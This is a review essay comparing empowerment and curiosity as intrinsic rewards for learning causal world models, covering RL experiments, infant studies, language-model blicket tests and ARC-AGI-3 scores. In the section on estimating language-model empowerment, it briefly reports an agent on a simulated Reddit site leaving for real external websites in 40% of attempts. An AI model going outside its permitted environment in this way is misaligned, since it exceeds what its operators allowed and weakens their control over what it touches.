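Suppose an agent in the locked room can either leave its model alone or add one variable: the door's position, the lamp or the colour of the walls. These four choices produce four different models, so the measure is 2 bits. If the goals are to open the door where it is now and to open it after someone moves it, only adding the door's position makes a difference. The four choices then lead to only two different outcomes, and the measure falls to 1 bit.

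Taken literally, the formula does not favour the better model. Once the agent has added the door's position, it could remove it again, so it still has a choice between two outcomes and still scores 1 bit. The system that Dai and colleagues built for grid-world games avoids this problem by scoring each proposed concept directly. Roughly, the score is

(chance that the concept is valid) × (total gain in success on blocked goals) − (cost of keeping it)

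The system plans for a set of practice goals with and without each concept, carries out the plans, and checks that it can still achieve the goals it could achieve before. This is a sensible way to build a compact model, but the score now measures usefulness for particular goals instead of mutual information.

The rules that the system kept look reusable. One was for going to an object to grab it, and another was for getting a key before moving on. The system discarded a rule for picking up an object at position (4, 2), which worked but helped with too few goals. Its final libraries were also smaller than those of WorldCoder, a program that accumulates the code it writes for each environment. They took up 8.0 kilobytes compared with WorldCoder's 18.3 in one game, and 4.4 compared with 7.1 in the other.

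PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy directly from task rewards, succeeded on 1% of held-out levels in the first game and 3% in the second, where the full system succeeded on nearly half. Gopnik would predict this pattern, but PPO had neither a planner nor a language model to propose concepts, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the reward.

In their simulated flask experiments, Dai and colleagues also varied how noisy the coarse, medium and fine readings were. Agents using representational empowerment chose medium detail 63% of the time when medium readings were most reliable, and fine detail 97% of the time when fine readings were. When coarse readings were most reliable, the agents still chose fine detail 91% of the time, because with 1,000 interventions they could average out the noise. With only 20 interventions, they chose coarse detail 59% of the time. Agents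 using ordinary empowerment preferred fine detail throughout.

### Delayed effects

If a lamp lights up three steps after the agent presses a button, the agent has no empowerment over it one step ahead, and a mask that connects only neighbouring time steps will miss the causal link. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate causal graph for each possible delay. The agent then estimates how likely each delay is and averages its control across the delays.

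The method also gives control a clearer role in causal discovery than ECL does. In a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent starts with basic actions and learns their direct effects, such as collecting wood. It then trains a policy to produce each effect, using empowerment as an extra reward. Once a policy succeeds more than half the time, the agent can use it as an intervention. For example, it can collect wood on purpose and discover that wood makes sticks and that sticks and stone make an axe. The agent in the two-lamp example needed a way to hold one lamp off before it could work out the wiring, and the Minecraft agent learns abilities of this kind for itself.

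These are not ideal interventions, since an agent that fetches wood also changes its own position. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat any later change as only a candidate effect and use the causal-discovery method to determine which candidates are real effects. The method assumes no hidden causes and needs discrete, labelled variables such as wood and stone.

Removing the empowerment reward lowered the success rate for making a stone axe from 99% to 83%, and for mining silver from 99% to 93%. The axe result varied widely across the five runs. The three simpler steps still succeeded at least 98% of the time. Better control should let the agent experiment on more of the causal graph, but the ablation does not confirm this, because Zhao and colleagues measured how often the agent reached each sub-goal and did not compare the graphs it learned with and without the reward.

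### What became of an earlier proposal

Dahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Empowerment and Causal Learning*, suggested empowerment as a way to connect reinforcement learning and causal learning. They called it an especially promising reward for agents that need to discover causal structure, and proposed tests with people and artificial agents.

The closest results in people come from Dai and Gopnik, who found correlations between empowerment and learning. Participants' motives for choosing tests seemed to depend on the problem. In the open-ended first study, they slightly favoured tests that spread their choices more evenly, but they avoided such tests in the second study, where the possible rules were known. In both studies they were especially likely to choose tests that offered both control and information, so it is hard to attribute their choices to either motive alone.

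Dai and colleagues came closest to a direct test in agents, because they assigned the motives and measured the graphs in their simulations. But their simulated agents did not learn a policy by reinforcement, and ECL's agents learned policies by seeking disagreement. A more direct test would run the version of ECL that maximises plain empowerment on the chemical graphs, where the right answer is known, and compare it with a curious agent given the same discovery method and number of steps.

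## Experiments comparing intrinsic rewards by the world models they produce

Researchers can test whether a drive for control produces better world models than curiosity does by giving each motive to the same kind of learner and comparing the results. Keller and colleagues did this with 24 intrinsic rewards, including four versions of empowerment. They judged each world model by how well an agent could use it for tasks it had not practised.

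Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated an agent that moved around and interacted with the objects it saw. The agent learned a model to predict the results of its actions, and it chose actions whose results the model predicted badly. The model then helped with two other tasks, predicting how objects would move and locating them.

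In 2020, Sekar and colleagues introduced Plan2Explore. Before acting, the agent simulates possible actions in its world model to look for new information, and it heads for places where several predictors disagree. Suppose five predictors put the chance that an unfamiliar lever opens a gate at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their variance is 0.1, so the lever is worth trying. For a familiar coin toss, all five give 0.5 and the variance is zero, although the toss remains unpredictable. With enough experience, an agent that seeks disagreement therefore avoids the noisy TV problem. After exploring, the agent uses the same world model to learn new tasks with little or no practice.

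Keller and colleagues started from this method. Most earlier comparisons used model-free agents, where it is hard to separate the effect of the reward from that of how the agent learns its representations.

### One agent, 24 rewards

All the agents share the design of DreamerV3, which learns a world model and then learns to act inside it. Exploration repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment and stores what it observes.
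2. It trains its world model, which consists of an encoder and a predictor with a memory, on the stored experience.
3. Starting from stored states, the world model generates imagined sequences of 15 steps. The intrinsic reward scores each step, and an exploration policy learns to choose actions with high scores.
4. The exploration policy returns to the environment and collects more experience.

The intrinsic reward affects the world model only through the experience that the exploration policy collects, so two rewards that led to identical behaviour would produce the same model.

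Nine of the rewards are curiosity rewards, four are entropy rewards and eleven are competence rewards. The competence rewards include the versions of empowerment and skill-learning methods such as DIAYN. Another agent acts at random for comparison.

Keller and colleagues also varied how the world model learns its internal states. DreamerV3's own method reconstructs each observation from the internal state, so that state has to keep most of what is visible. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's compressed version of the next observation. R2-Dreamer matches the internal state to the compressed version of the current observation and discourages features from duplicating information.

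### How they measured transfer

In the zero-shot tests, a separate predictor learns which states earn the task reward, using experience the agent collected while exploring for intrinsic reward. A task policy then learns entirely from sequences generated by the world model, and the researchers test it in the real environment. The agent therefore has examples of task rewards, but these cannot influence its exploration or its world model.

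For few-shot adaptation, Keller and colleagues keep the world model and the stored experience but replace the task policy and the reward predictor with untrained ones. They train these for 5,000 updates in imagination. The agent then trains on the real task for 200,000 steps for running or 500,000 for Craftax, a fast version of Crafter. Earlier studies often let the agent keep its exploration policy, so an early advantage could come from that policy as well as from the world model.

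The multi-task tests use one world model for several rewards. A simulated walking robot explores in the environment used for the standing task, and the researchers then test the model on standing, walking and running.

Some agents receive readings from a simulated body's joints, and others receive 64×64-pixel images. Exploration lasts one million steps for the simulated bodies and five million for Craftax, where the agent sees only images.

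### Curiosity came first

In a test on 25 control tasks, many of the intrinsically motivated agents matched agents trained on the task itself when given joint readings. Several curiosity rewards tied for the highest scores.

Craftax was much harder. The best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score without practice, and plain prediction error worked especially well as a reward. Many of the entropy and competence rewards that had beaten random actions on the control tasks gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues point to the structure of Craftax, where an agent has to remember what it has found and combine it over long sequences. Images alone cannot explain the drop, because curiosity and entropy rewards worked well with images of the walking robot.

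To compare the families, they ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and took the best four from each family, with the representation method that suited that family best. The curiosity rewards placed about fifth on average, the entropy rewards about ninth and the competence rewards about twelfth. Competence finished in the middle of the ranking even though the selection favoured it, as its best four came from eleven candidates and the entropy family had only four candidates.

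Small changes within a family of rewards made a large difference. The table shows how much some of the rewards improved few-shot performance over training from scratch, as a percentage of the task-trained agent's score. Each figure is an average over nine settings.

| Reward | What it pays for | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction error | Error in predicting the next internal state | 17.7 |
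| ICM | The same error, in features that help to identify the agent's action | 12.8 |
| Disagreement | Variance among five predictors | 19.8 |
| RND | Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | 20.1 |
| Never Give Up | RND's reward multiplied by short-term novelty | 23.8 |
| APT | Distance from similar states in memory | −1.7 |
| Proto-RL | The same kind of distance, in features learned by grouping similar states | 25.8 |

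Curiosity rewards lead as a family, but the highest figure here is for Proto-RL, an entropy reward. Proto-RL and APT both reward distance from familiar states, yet their results differ by more than the gaps between the families' typical results would suggest. Keller and colleagues used their own variant of APT, which trains its features to increase the agent's novelty score, so an agent could score well partly because its features had changed.

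### Never Give Up

Keller and colleagues found that a reward called Never Give Up, which Badia and colleagues introduced in 2020, gave the best results overall on image-based tasks that require combining several steps. It multiplies short-term novelty, which falls as the agent sees similar states in the same sequence, by lifelong novelty, which falls as states become familiar over all of training.

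Suppose an agent in Craftax enters a kind of cave it has hardly ever seen. Short-term novelty might be 1 and lifelong novelty 4, for a reward of 4. If the agent stays where it is, short-term novelty might fall to 0.1, and the reward to 0.4. A tree that the agent knows well but has not seen recently might score 1 on both, for a reward of 1. The agent therefore has reason to keep moving and to prefer places it has rarely or never seen.

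After exploring with this reward and then practising for 500,000 steps, the agent scored 15.8 in Craftax. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8. The world model therefore made practice roughly six times as efficient.

This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. For a single task, exploring first took 5.5 million steps in total, against 3.1 million for learning the task directly. If exploration saved as many steps on a second task, the totals would be 6 million and 6.2 million, so exploring first would take slightly fewer steps. Reusing the model across tasks would therefore justify the exploration, but in Craftax there was only one task.

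Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up succeeded because it adds a memory that the world model lacks. But in their version, the short-term memory covers only the current imagined sequence of 15 steps, so it can't include something the agent found a hundred steps earlier. The lifelong part retains information for longer, but RND also has this longer-term memory.

Another possible explanation is that Never Give Up's reward partly reflects what the agent controls. It measures short-term novelty in features that help predict which action led from one state to the next, and such features tend to leave out changes the agent did not cause. But ICM uses the same kind of features and did worse than plain prediction error. The reason for Never Give Up's success is still unclear.

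In Craftax, increasing the task policy's updates in imagination from 5,000 to 50,000 improved its performance before practice but made it learn less from practice. At 500,000 updates, this initial improvement disappeared and adaptation was much worse. Keller and colleagues think the world model may predict familiar situations well but the steps needed for further progress badly. A policy that trains for a long time inside such a model could become committed to behavior suited to what the model already covers. With images of the walking robot, more training in imagination helped both before and after practice.

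### Standing, walking and running

The walking robot experiment most directly tests whether a task reward produces a less reusable world model than an intrinsic reward. One agent explored for an intrinsic reward, while another learned to stand using a task reward. Keller and colleagues then used each agent's world model to train policies for walking and running, without further practice in the environment.

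They calculated the gain on each task as

100 × (score with the explorer's model − score with the standing agent's model) / score of an agent trained on the task

The task-trained agents scored about 944 for walking and 553 for running. For example, if an explorer's model supported a running score of 400 and the standing agent's model supported 200, the gain would be 36 percentage points.

Curiosity again did best. With either joint readings or images, the best models let the robot perform as well as a task-trained agent, or nearly as well. When the agents saw only images, competence rewards did much worse than curiosity and entropy rewards, which still did well. The best representation method also depended on the input. R2-Dreamer worked well with joint readings, and DreamerV3's reconstruction worked well for curiosity and entropy with images.

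A plausible explanation is that a robot that has learned to stand gets a lot of experience standing but little taking steps, so its model has few chances to learn what happens when it moves its legs quickly. This supports Gopnik's view that learning for one task can leave an agent badly prepared for another. It does not support the stronger contrast between a causal model and a state-action mapping, because the standing agent also had a world model, though a less useful one.

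The data may be only part of the explanation, because Keller and colleagues also let the task reward directly adjust the world model's internal states when they train an agent on a task. The standing agent's model may therefore have specialised in standing, just as the representations in Bastankhah and colleagues' maze became less sensitive to position along the direction that earned no reward.

The test also changes only the goal. The robot's body, the floor and gravity stay the same, so an accurate predictive model is enough, just as the simple model in the locked room was enough for walking to a new place. To test for causal knowledge, the researchers would have to change the rules, perhaps by making one leg heavier and telling the agent about it. The walking robot's world model also has no causal graph to inspect. It keeps its memory in 2,048 numbers, and the design doesn't make any of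 them represent a leg, the floor or a force. Keller and colleagues therefore measure how useful a model is for prediction and control, and a model can score well while still getting some causes wrong.

### The robot kitchen

Keller and colleagues ran a similar test with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. The task-trained agent learned to move a kettle, while the other agents explored the same kitchen to earn their intrinsic rewards. The researchers then tested the world models on other tasks, such as using a light switch and sliding open a cabinet, and counted a success only if the object ended in the right position.

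Transfer in the kitchen was uneven. The arm succeeded at the microwave task every time with a model built using RND, a curiosity reward. None of the 24 intrinsic rewards produced a model that let the arm open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL's model let it operate the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

A world model can be excellent for one object and useless for another nearby, probably because the agent explored some objects much more thoroughly than others. An agent that has hardly ever moved a hinge, for example, has little data for predicting how it will turn. Keller and colleagues caution against using these results to rank the methods precisely, because different groups of agents ran on different versions of the software.

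### Why control is hard to estimate from images

The poor results for competence rewards seem to count against Gopnik's claim, because empowerment is a competence reward. But Keller and colleagues suspect that these rewards did poorly because mutual information is hard to estimate from complex observations.

When skill learning begins, the skills look much alike, so the discriminator tells them apart little better than chance and the agent gets little guidance. Once the discriminator finds any reliable difference, even a trivial one, the agent can earn a high reward by exaggerating it.

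Suppose a four-legged robot moves around a square arena divided into 576 one-metre squares. The ability to reach any square at will is worth log₂ 576, or 9.17 bits. If the discriminator can distinguish 1,000 positions of a single leg joint, the ability to choose among them is worth 9.97 bits. The robot can therefore earn more reward by moving one joint than by learning to reach every square. Images contain many more small differences of this kind.

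The four empowerment rewards have further problems because Keller and colleagues simplified them to fit the common design. All four use local approximations, such as estimating control only one step ahead, and two omit the search for the best distribution of actions, which is part of the definition of empowerment. One of the four is based on increases in estimated control, which makes it the closest counterpart to Gopnik's empowerment gain, but the estimate can rise when the agent's real control does not.

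A one-step estimate also gives a weak signal in a game like Craftax. If an agent has six actions with different results and then acquires the materials for a seventh, its one-step empowerment rises by only 0.22 bits, from log₂ 6 to log₂ 7. Errors in the estimate could easily hide this difference, even if the seventh action makes a tool needed for the rest of the game.

Finally, the design discards the skills. The world model does not account for which skill the agent is using, and the task policies cannot use the skills. Keller and colleagues did this so that every reward would affect the model only through data. This is right for testing whether seeking control produces a better model, but it removes an advantage that competence rewards might have in practice. An agent that had learned to walk to a tree could have used that skill as a single step in a plan.

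### An agent that seeks empowered states

*Scaling Empowered Agents* describes a better way to estimate empowerment in large environments. The method, SEE, uses one policy to carry out skills and another to look for states from which the skills can do the most. Skill-learning methods usually combine these two jobs.

In each episode, the seeking policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps. The agent then follows a randomly chosen skill for the rest of the episode. A discriminator learns to identify the skill from the state where it began and a second state, which comes on average about 100 steps later for the simulated robots and 20 for Craftax. If the discriminator can usually identify the skill, the starting state must offer many distinct options. The seeking policy's reward is the estimate of empowerment at that starting state.

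In one test, a four-legged robot's empowerment counted only the position of a ball. Far from the ball, the robot had no skill that could move it, so the discriminator could only guess which skill was used, and the empowerment estimate was about zero. Close to the ball, the robot could kick it in different directions. So the seeking policy learned to walk to the ball, and the robot learned skills that kicked it away. When empowerment covered the robot's whole state instead, the robot walked to the middle of the arena. In a third test, a robot gripper moved behind some blocks, where its skills could knock them in different directions.

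SEE discourages trivial differences in two ways. It adds random noise to the states used to train the robots' discriminator, so that differences smaller than the noise hardly count. It also restricts the discriminator to a simple comparison between the starting and later states. With this restriction, the ball reached 539 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 280 when the discriminator was more flexible.

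In Craftax, SEE achieved 7 or 8 of the game's 22 goals per episode after a billion steps, without any reward for them. The best previous result for an intrinsic reward after the same amount of training was about 5.5. The SEE agent collected materials, made tools and fought off monsters, and early in training it built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. Lidayan and colleagues had found that training an agent to seek empowerment in Crafter took too much computation, so SEE provides some of the missing evidence.

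SEE's designers gave it considerable help in achieving this result. It received 1,345 numbers describing the game, whereas Keller and colleagues' agents worked from images. In Craftax, the designers limited its empowerment to the agent's 12 inventory entries because they did not want to reward control over hunger or health, which might include learning how to get hurt. Many of the game's goals consist of adding something to the inventory, so this choice brings the intrinsic reward closer to the score. SEE also copied states of the game and tried new skills from those copies, which an infant or a physical robot cannot do.

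### Is the principle or the approximation at fault?

The robot experiments with SEE are strong evidence that poor estimates of empowerment account for at least some of its poor results. The experiments also tested two older methods, Mohamed and Rezende's and LatentGCE, from 2021. Neither learned to move to the middle of the arena or reliably stayed close to the ball or the blocks. Keller and colleagues adapted all four of their empowerment rewards from these two methods. Since the older methods failed even when they received positions and joint angles directly, image inputs can explain only part of empowerment's poor results.

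The representation also matters. In Craftax, competence rewards worked better with NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer than with the method that reconstructs the whole image. Bastankhah and colleagues also used METRA, a skill-learning method that was not among the 24 rewards, to learn useful representations of a robot kitchen from images. Agents can therefore learn about control from images, at least in a small environment.

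But some of SEE's results count against the principle. To encourage exploration, SEE starts training without the term that makes its skill reward estimate a lower bound on empowerment, then gradually adds it. The agent achieved the most goals, more than 9, when the designers never added the term, and far fewer when they included it from the start. Some of SEE's success may therefore come from an incentive to explore that strict empowerment lacks.

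An agent that seeks control may also collect uneven data, because it can neglect an unreliable lock. An agent rewarded for disagreement among its predictors would keep returning to the lock until their predictions converged. If a later task depends on that lock, the curious agent will have the more useful model. SEE's agent partly avoids this problem by trying skills at random after it reaches an empowered state, but the skills are still meant to produce distinguishable results.

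SEE shows that an agent can seek empowerment successfully in a large environment, which Keller and colleagues' results with empowerment rewards had given little reason to expect. But SEE learns no predictive world model and its experiments include no transfer to a new task, so it is unknown whether the experience it collects would train a better model than curiosity does. It is hard even to guess, because SEE trained for two billion steps in Craftax, while Keller and colleagues' agents explored for five million. On present evidence, curiosity is the better way to build a reusable predictive model, but the evidence against empowerment is mainly about the available methods of estimating it.

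### Curiosity in infants and neural networks

Studies of young children also suggest that curiosity plays a role in learning. Keller and colleagues cite experiments in which infants investigated objects that had appeared to break the laws of physics, and preschoolers preferred to play with toys whose workings were unclear.

Bownds (2026) reports in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* that Poli and colleagues tested curiosity-driven exploration in 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months, then built the same mechanisms into artificial neural networks. The networks chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise and worked within physical constraints like those of a brain. They came to resemble the adult brain in their architecture, reproduced features of how human synapses develop, and showed compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways.

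Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity and the physical constraints together are enough to produce these results, but this does not show how much of the generalisation came from curiosity. The researchers also supplied the 20 tasks, so curiosity determined what to practise but did not replace task learning. Bownds adds that matching selected properties of the brain does not show that infants' brains develop in the same way.

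Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that children aged 20 to 23 months learn new words better when they choose what to learn about (*No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants’ novel word learning*).

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026), in *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, trained simulated robots to learn language through their own actions by carrying out instructions such as "push red cube". Curiosity made the robots learn faster. They also generalised markedly better when the instructions combined elements from a larger set, so the variety of the training world mattered as well as curiosity.

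## Whether language models learn causal rules without an intrinsic reward

Large language models may acquire causal knowledge without a drive for control. They first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and their developers then train them further, partly with rewards for good answers and completed tasks. No developer of the models in this section has described a reward for control. If such a model can figure out how an unfamiliar device works and use what it learns in new situations, a drive for control is not the only source of transferable causal knowledge.

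### What text can teach

Yiu and colleagues write that large models have very limited ability to infer and learn causes. They attribute the ability the models do have to patterns in text and pictures made by people, who have causal models. A language model might link the words "fire" and "smoke" without any idea that fire causes smoke, whereas even very young children build new causal models of the world. Gopnik (2026) also contrasts children with AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, using stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child.

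*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier evidence for the view that language models pass on causal knowledge that people produced, which Yiu and others have called "cultural transmission". In a 2024 test by Jin and colleagues, 17 language models, including GPT-4, performed near chance on pure causal inference. Chi and colleagues found in the same year that performance dropped sharply on causal questions that were newer than the models' training data. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

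Learning from text is different from watching events, however. Even if the lamp and the key always matched in the locked room, a sentence such as "The electrician left the lamp on, but without the key the door stayed shut" could show which one opened the door. People's writing is full of such reports, so a reader can learn the results of interventions without making any. This resembles the third-person stage in Gopnik's account of development. It could teach a model a great deal about causes that people have already found, but it does not explain how a model could find new ones.

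### Adults and models test the same machine

Precup, Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues gave adults and language models the same unfamiliar machine to investigate. It worked like a blicket detector, but they called the active objects "nexioms" to reduce the influence of earlier experiments. Participants put any combination of four objects on the machine, saw whether it switched on, and stopped testing when they liked. They then said which objects were nexioms and whether the machine needed all of them (the conjunctive rule) or any one (the disjunctive rule). There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, so a random guess would get both the set and the rule right one time in 32.

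Of the 306 adults, 102 ran their own tests, half with each rule. Six models from 2025 each did 24 trials per rule.

| | Fully correct, conjunctive | Fully correct, disjunctive | Average tests when correct, conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% | 11.2 |
| gpt-5 | 92% | 100% | 10.4 |
| gpt-5-mini | 63% | 96% | 10.9 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 42% | 79% | 13.8 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 33% | 100% | 8.0 |
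| o4-mini | 25% | 75% | 7.5 |
| deepseek-chat | 4% | 46% | 12.0 |

Precup and colleagues conclude that some models approach human accuracy but often explore less efficiently. This understates gpt-5's performance. It was right more often than the average adult on both rules, and when it solved the conjunctive problem, it used slightly fewer tests than successful adults did. It falls short only of six "top" adults, who averaged 8.5 tests. Their perfect accuracy means little, because Precup and colleagues selected them for it. However, gpt-5's 24 conjunctive trials covered only six different arrangements, four times each, with the model's randomness set to zero, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate problems would be.

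Adults averaged 9.6 tests on the conjunctive problem overall, which implies that those who got it wrong averaged about 6.3. Many of them may have stopped too soon.

Neither people nor models came close to the most efficient strategy. A learner who knew that only these two rules were possible could solve the conjunctive problem in four tests by leaving out a different object each time. The machine would stay off exactly when a nexiom was missing, and no disjunctive rule could leave it off in two of these tests and on in the other two. The disjunctive problem can also be solved in four tests, by testing each object alone. Conjunctive rules are therefore harder partly because learners tend to start with single objects. The adults were also at a disadvantage because they heard about the two rules only after they had finished testing.

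Two more groups of adults were compared with the first to see whether it matters who chooses the tests. One group watched the tests that the first group had run. With the conjunctive rule, 45% of the watchers identified the nexioms, compared with 69% of those who had chosen the tests, so having more evidence does not explain the advantage. The other group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% identified the nexioms. Seeing results from a test other than the one they proposed could easily confuse people, so the 12% figure may reflect this confusion more than a lack of control.

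If Gopnik's claim is right, choosing one's own interventions should help. But the same would be expected if agents wanted information, and gpt-5 did well with no known motivation of either kind. Its training text certainly covered how to run a controlled test, though not which objects were nexioms.

### When the rule changes

A harder problem is discovering that the world works in a way the learner had not considered. Alderete and colleagues tested this with a detector whose rule changed partway through the experiment. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about conjunctive and disjunctive rules, but not that the rule might change.

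They compared the plain model with two assisted versions over 1,085 trials. The first had a written plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the evidence, and verify the conclusion. The second also had monitors. A smaller model regularly scored, from 0 to 10, how strongly the evidence suggested that a previously reliable rule had stopped working. At a score of 6 or more, the system alerted the agent that the rule appeared to have changed and added a stage for investigating the change.

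The plan accounted for 94% of the improvement in accuracy. The monitors helped by stopping the agent from settling on the old rule before it had considered a change. Neither addition reliably helped when the order of the objects mattered or when the detector worked only some of the time, although the designers had written monitors for those cases.

This supports a narrower version of Gopnik's view. The model could look for causes among the kinds of rule it had been told about, but people supplied the idea that a rule might change. The experiment also tested only one model, from 2025. Because the model's task was to find the rule, the experiment does not show what a model would learn if it explored without a task.

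### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. At the launch in March 2026, the best AI system, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%.

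Scores then rose very fast. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the 7.8% for GPT-5.6, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September scores. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for November in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| 2026 | Best score listed | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
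| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what information they retain. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores.

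For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The model therefore seems to store what it learns about a game in its working record of that game and to lose much of that knowledge when the record is lost, whereas a child who works out a toy can remember it a week later.

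### What the games show about causal models

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. An agent that built up a state-action mapping by trial and error could hardly learn so quickly. The comparison with people is less straightforward because ARC Prize paid participants a bonus for each game they completed but none for using few actions, so they had little reason to think long before each move.

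Astra's notes are more direct evidence. They record where objects are, how they interact and which sequence of changes should solve the level, in a shorthand the model invented during play. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. It built a maze solver for the game tu93, then added rules for combat, a model of moving patrols, and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. It kept and extended the earlier rules as the game became more complicated, which is a modest form of transfer.

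ARC Prize designed the benchmark to test whether AI can "efficiently synthesize causal world models" and concludes that Astra can. This conclusion is reasonable if "causal" means predicting the effects of the player's actions. The stricter meaning requires predicting the effects of interventions never tried before. In a deterministic game, a model that accurately predicts the effects of the player's moves can be enough to win. The simple model in the locked room was similarly enough until someone moved the door.

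An experimenter could test whether Astra represents the patrols in tu93 separately from the rest of the game. After Astra finishes the game, the experimenter would announce that the patrols now move two squares at a time and see whether it wins on the first attempt. If Astra has represented the patrols separately, it should need to change only that part. ARC Prize reports no test of this kind and says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

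In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds and uses symbolic world models, an approach he has advocated for years. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects it to work best where a program can check the answers. He also complains that little is known about how the system works. This lack of information affects the comparison with Gopnik's claim, because outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI rewarded exploration during training.

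An open competition entry avoids some of this uncertainty. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-weight language model, with no training on the test games and no learned exploration policy. It tries a few actions at a time to test a hypothesis, then writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs to files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. However, the designers told it to work this way, and one of the submissions switched after six hours to a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the final results.

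### Measuring how much control a model has

If a causal model brings control, more capable language models should have more empowerment even if nobody rewarded them for it. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They measured the control an agent actually exercises, which *Scaling Empowered Agents* calls effective empowerment. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's action and the state a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visited.

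Counting states does not work with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore trained a network to convert descriptions into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They scored how well the present description and the action together identify the later description among unrelated ones, then did the same with the present description alone. The difference estimates how much the action helps. In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the exact values can be calculated, the estimates ranked states in nearly the right order (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94).

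Agents with higher effective empowerment generally earned more task reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and rewards fell too. On simulated websites, empowerment correlated closely with reward in three of four domains, but the correlation across all four combined was only 0.39.

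Part of this relationship follows from the method. The agents received varied goals, which were not inputs to the estimator. Suppose an agent is at a junction and its goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If it always reaches the goal, its action varies with the goal and determines where it ends up, so it scores 1 bit. If it always turns left, it succeeds half the time and scores zero. An agent that is good at reaching many goals will therefore score highly whether or not it values control. An agent with a single goal and a fixed route would score zero even if it understood the building perfectly.

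There were exceptions. On the simulated Reddit site, one model went to real external websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its empowerment but did not help with its task. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Choosing among error messages is control in the formal sense, but it is useless, like the robot's control over tiny movements of one leg joint.

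Song and colleagues also made the games larger without changing the rules. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum and their rewards dropped. The researchers expect that people who understood the rules would be less affected. The agents may not have learned rules that carry over to larger versions, or they may have planned badly, since more disks also require longer plans. These agents used models from 2024, long before Astra.

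### Independent discovery or borrowed methods

Yiu and colleagues do not say that seeking control is the only way to learn causes, but Gopnik's contrast between an intrinsic drive and a task reward is much weaker if text, task rewards and scale can produce a system that learns the rules of new games in fewer actions than people. The hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3 are new to the model, so it cannot simply recall them, and the evidence no longer supports claims that language models only repeat known causal facts.

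A defender of Gopnik's view can reply that language models borrow people's methods as well as their facts. Over centuries of experiment, people learned to change one thing at a time, write down failed hypotheses and check predictions, and they have described these habits at length. On this reading, people's drive to explore produced the methods before the models were trained. Infants who kick to move a mobile have read nothing, so their motive must come from somewhere else.

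This reply is plausible, but any success by a language model could be explained as borrowing. To make it testable, researchers could train two models on equal amounts of text, one without descriptions of experiments, and let both explore a new environment with no task. They would then change one rule, announce the change and set a goal. If the model trained without the descriptions explored badly and failed to adapt, that would support the borrowing explanation. If adding a reward for control fixed both problems, that would also support Gopnik's larger claim.

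Language models have also begun to use knowledge that other language models gained through exploration. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent using GPT-5.6 that won all 183 levels of the 25 public games and wrote manuals for the games. Using those manuals, a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4.
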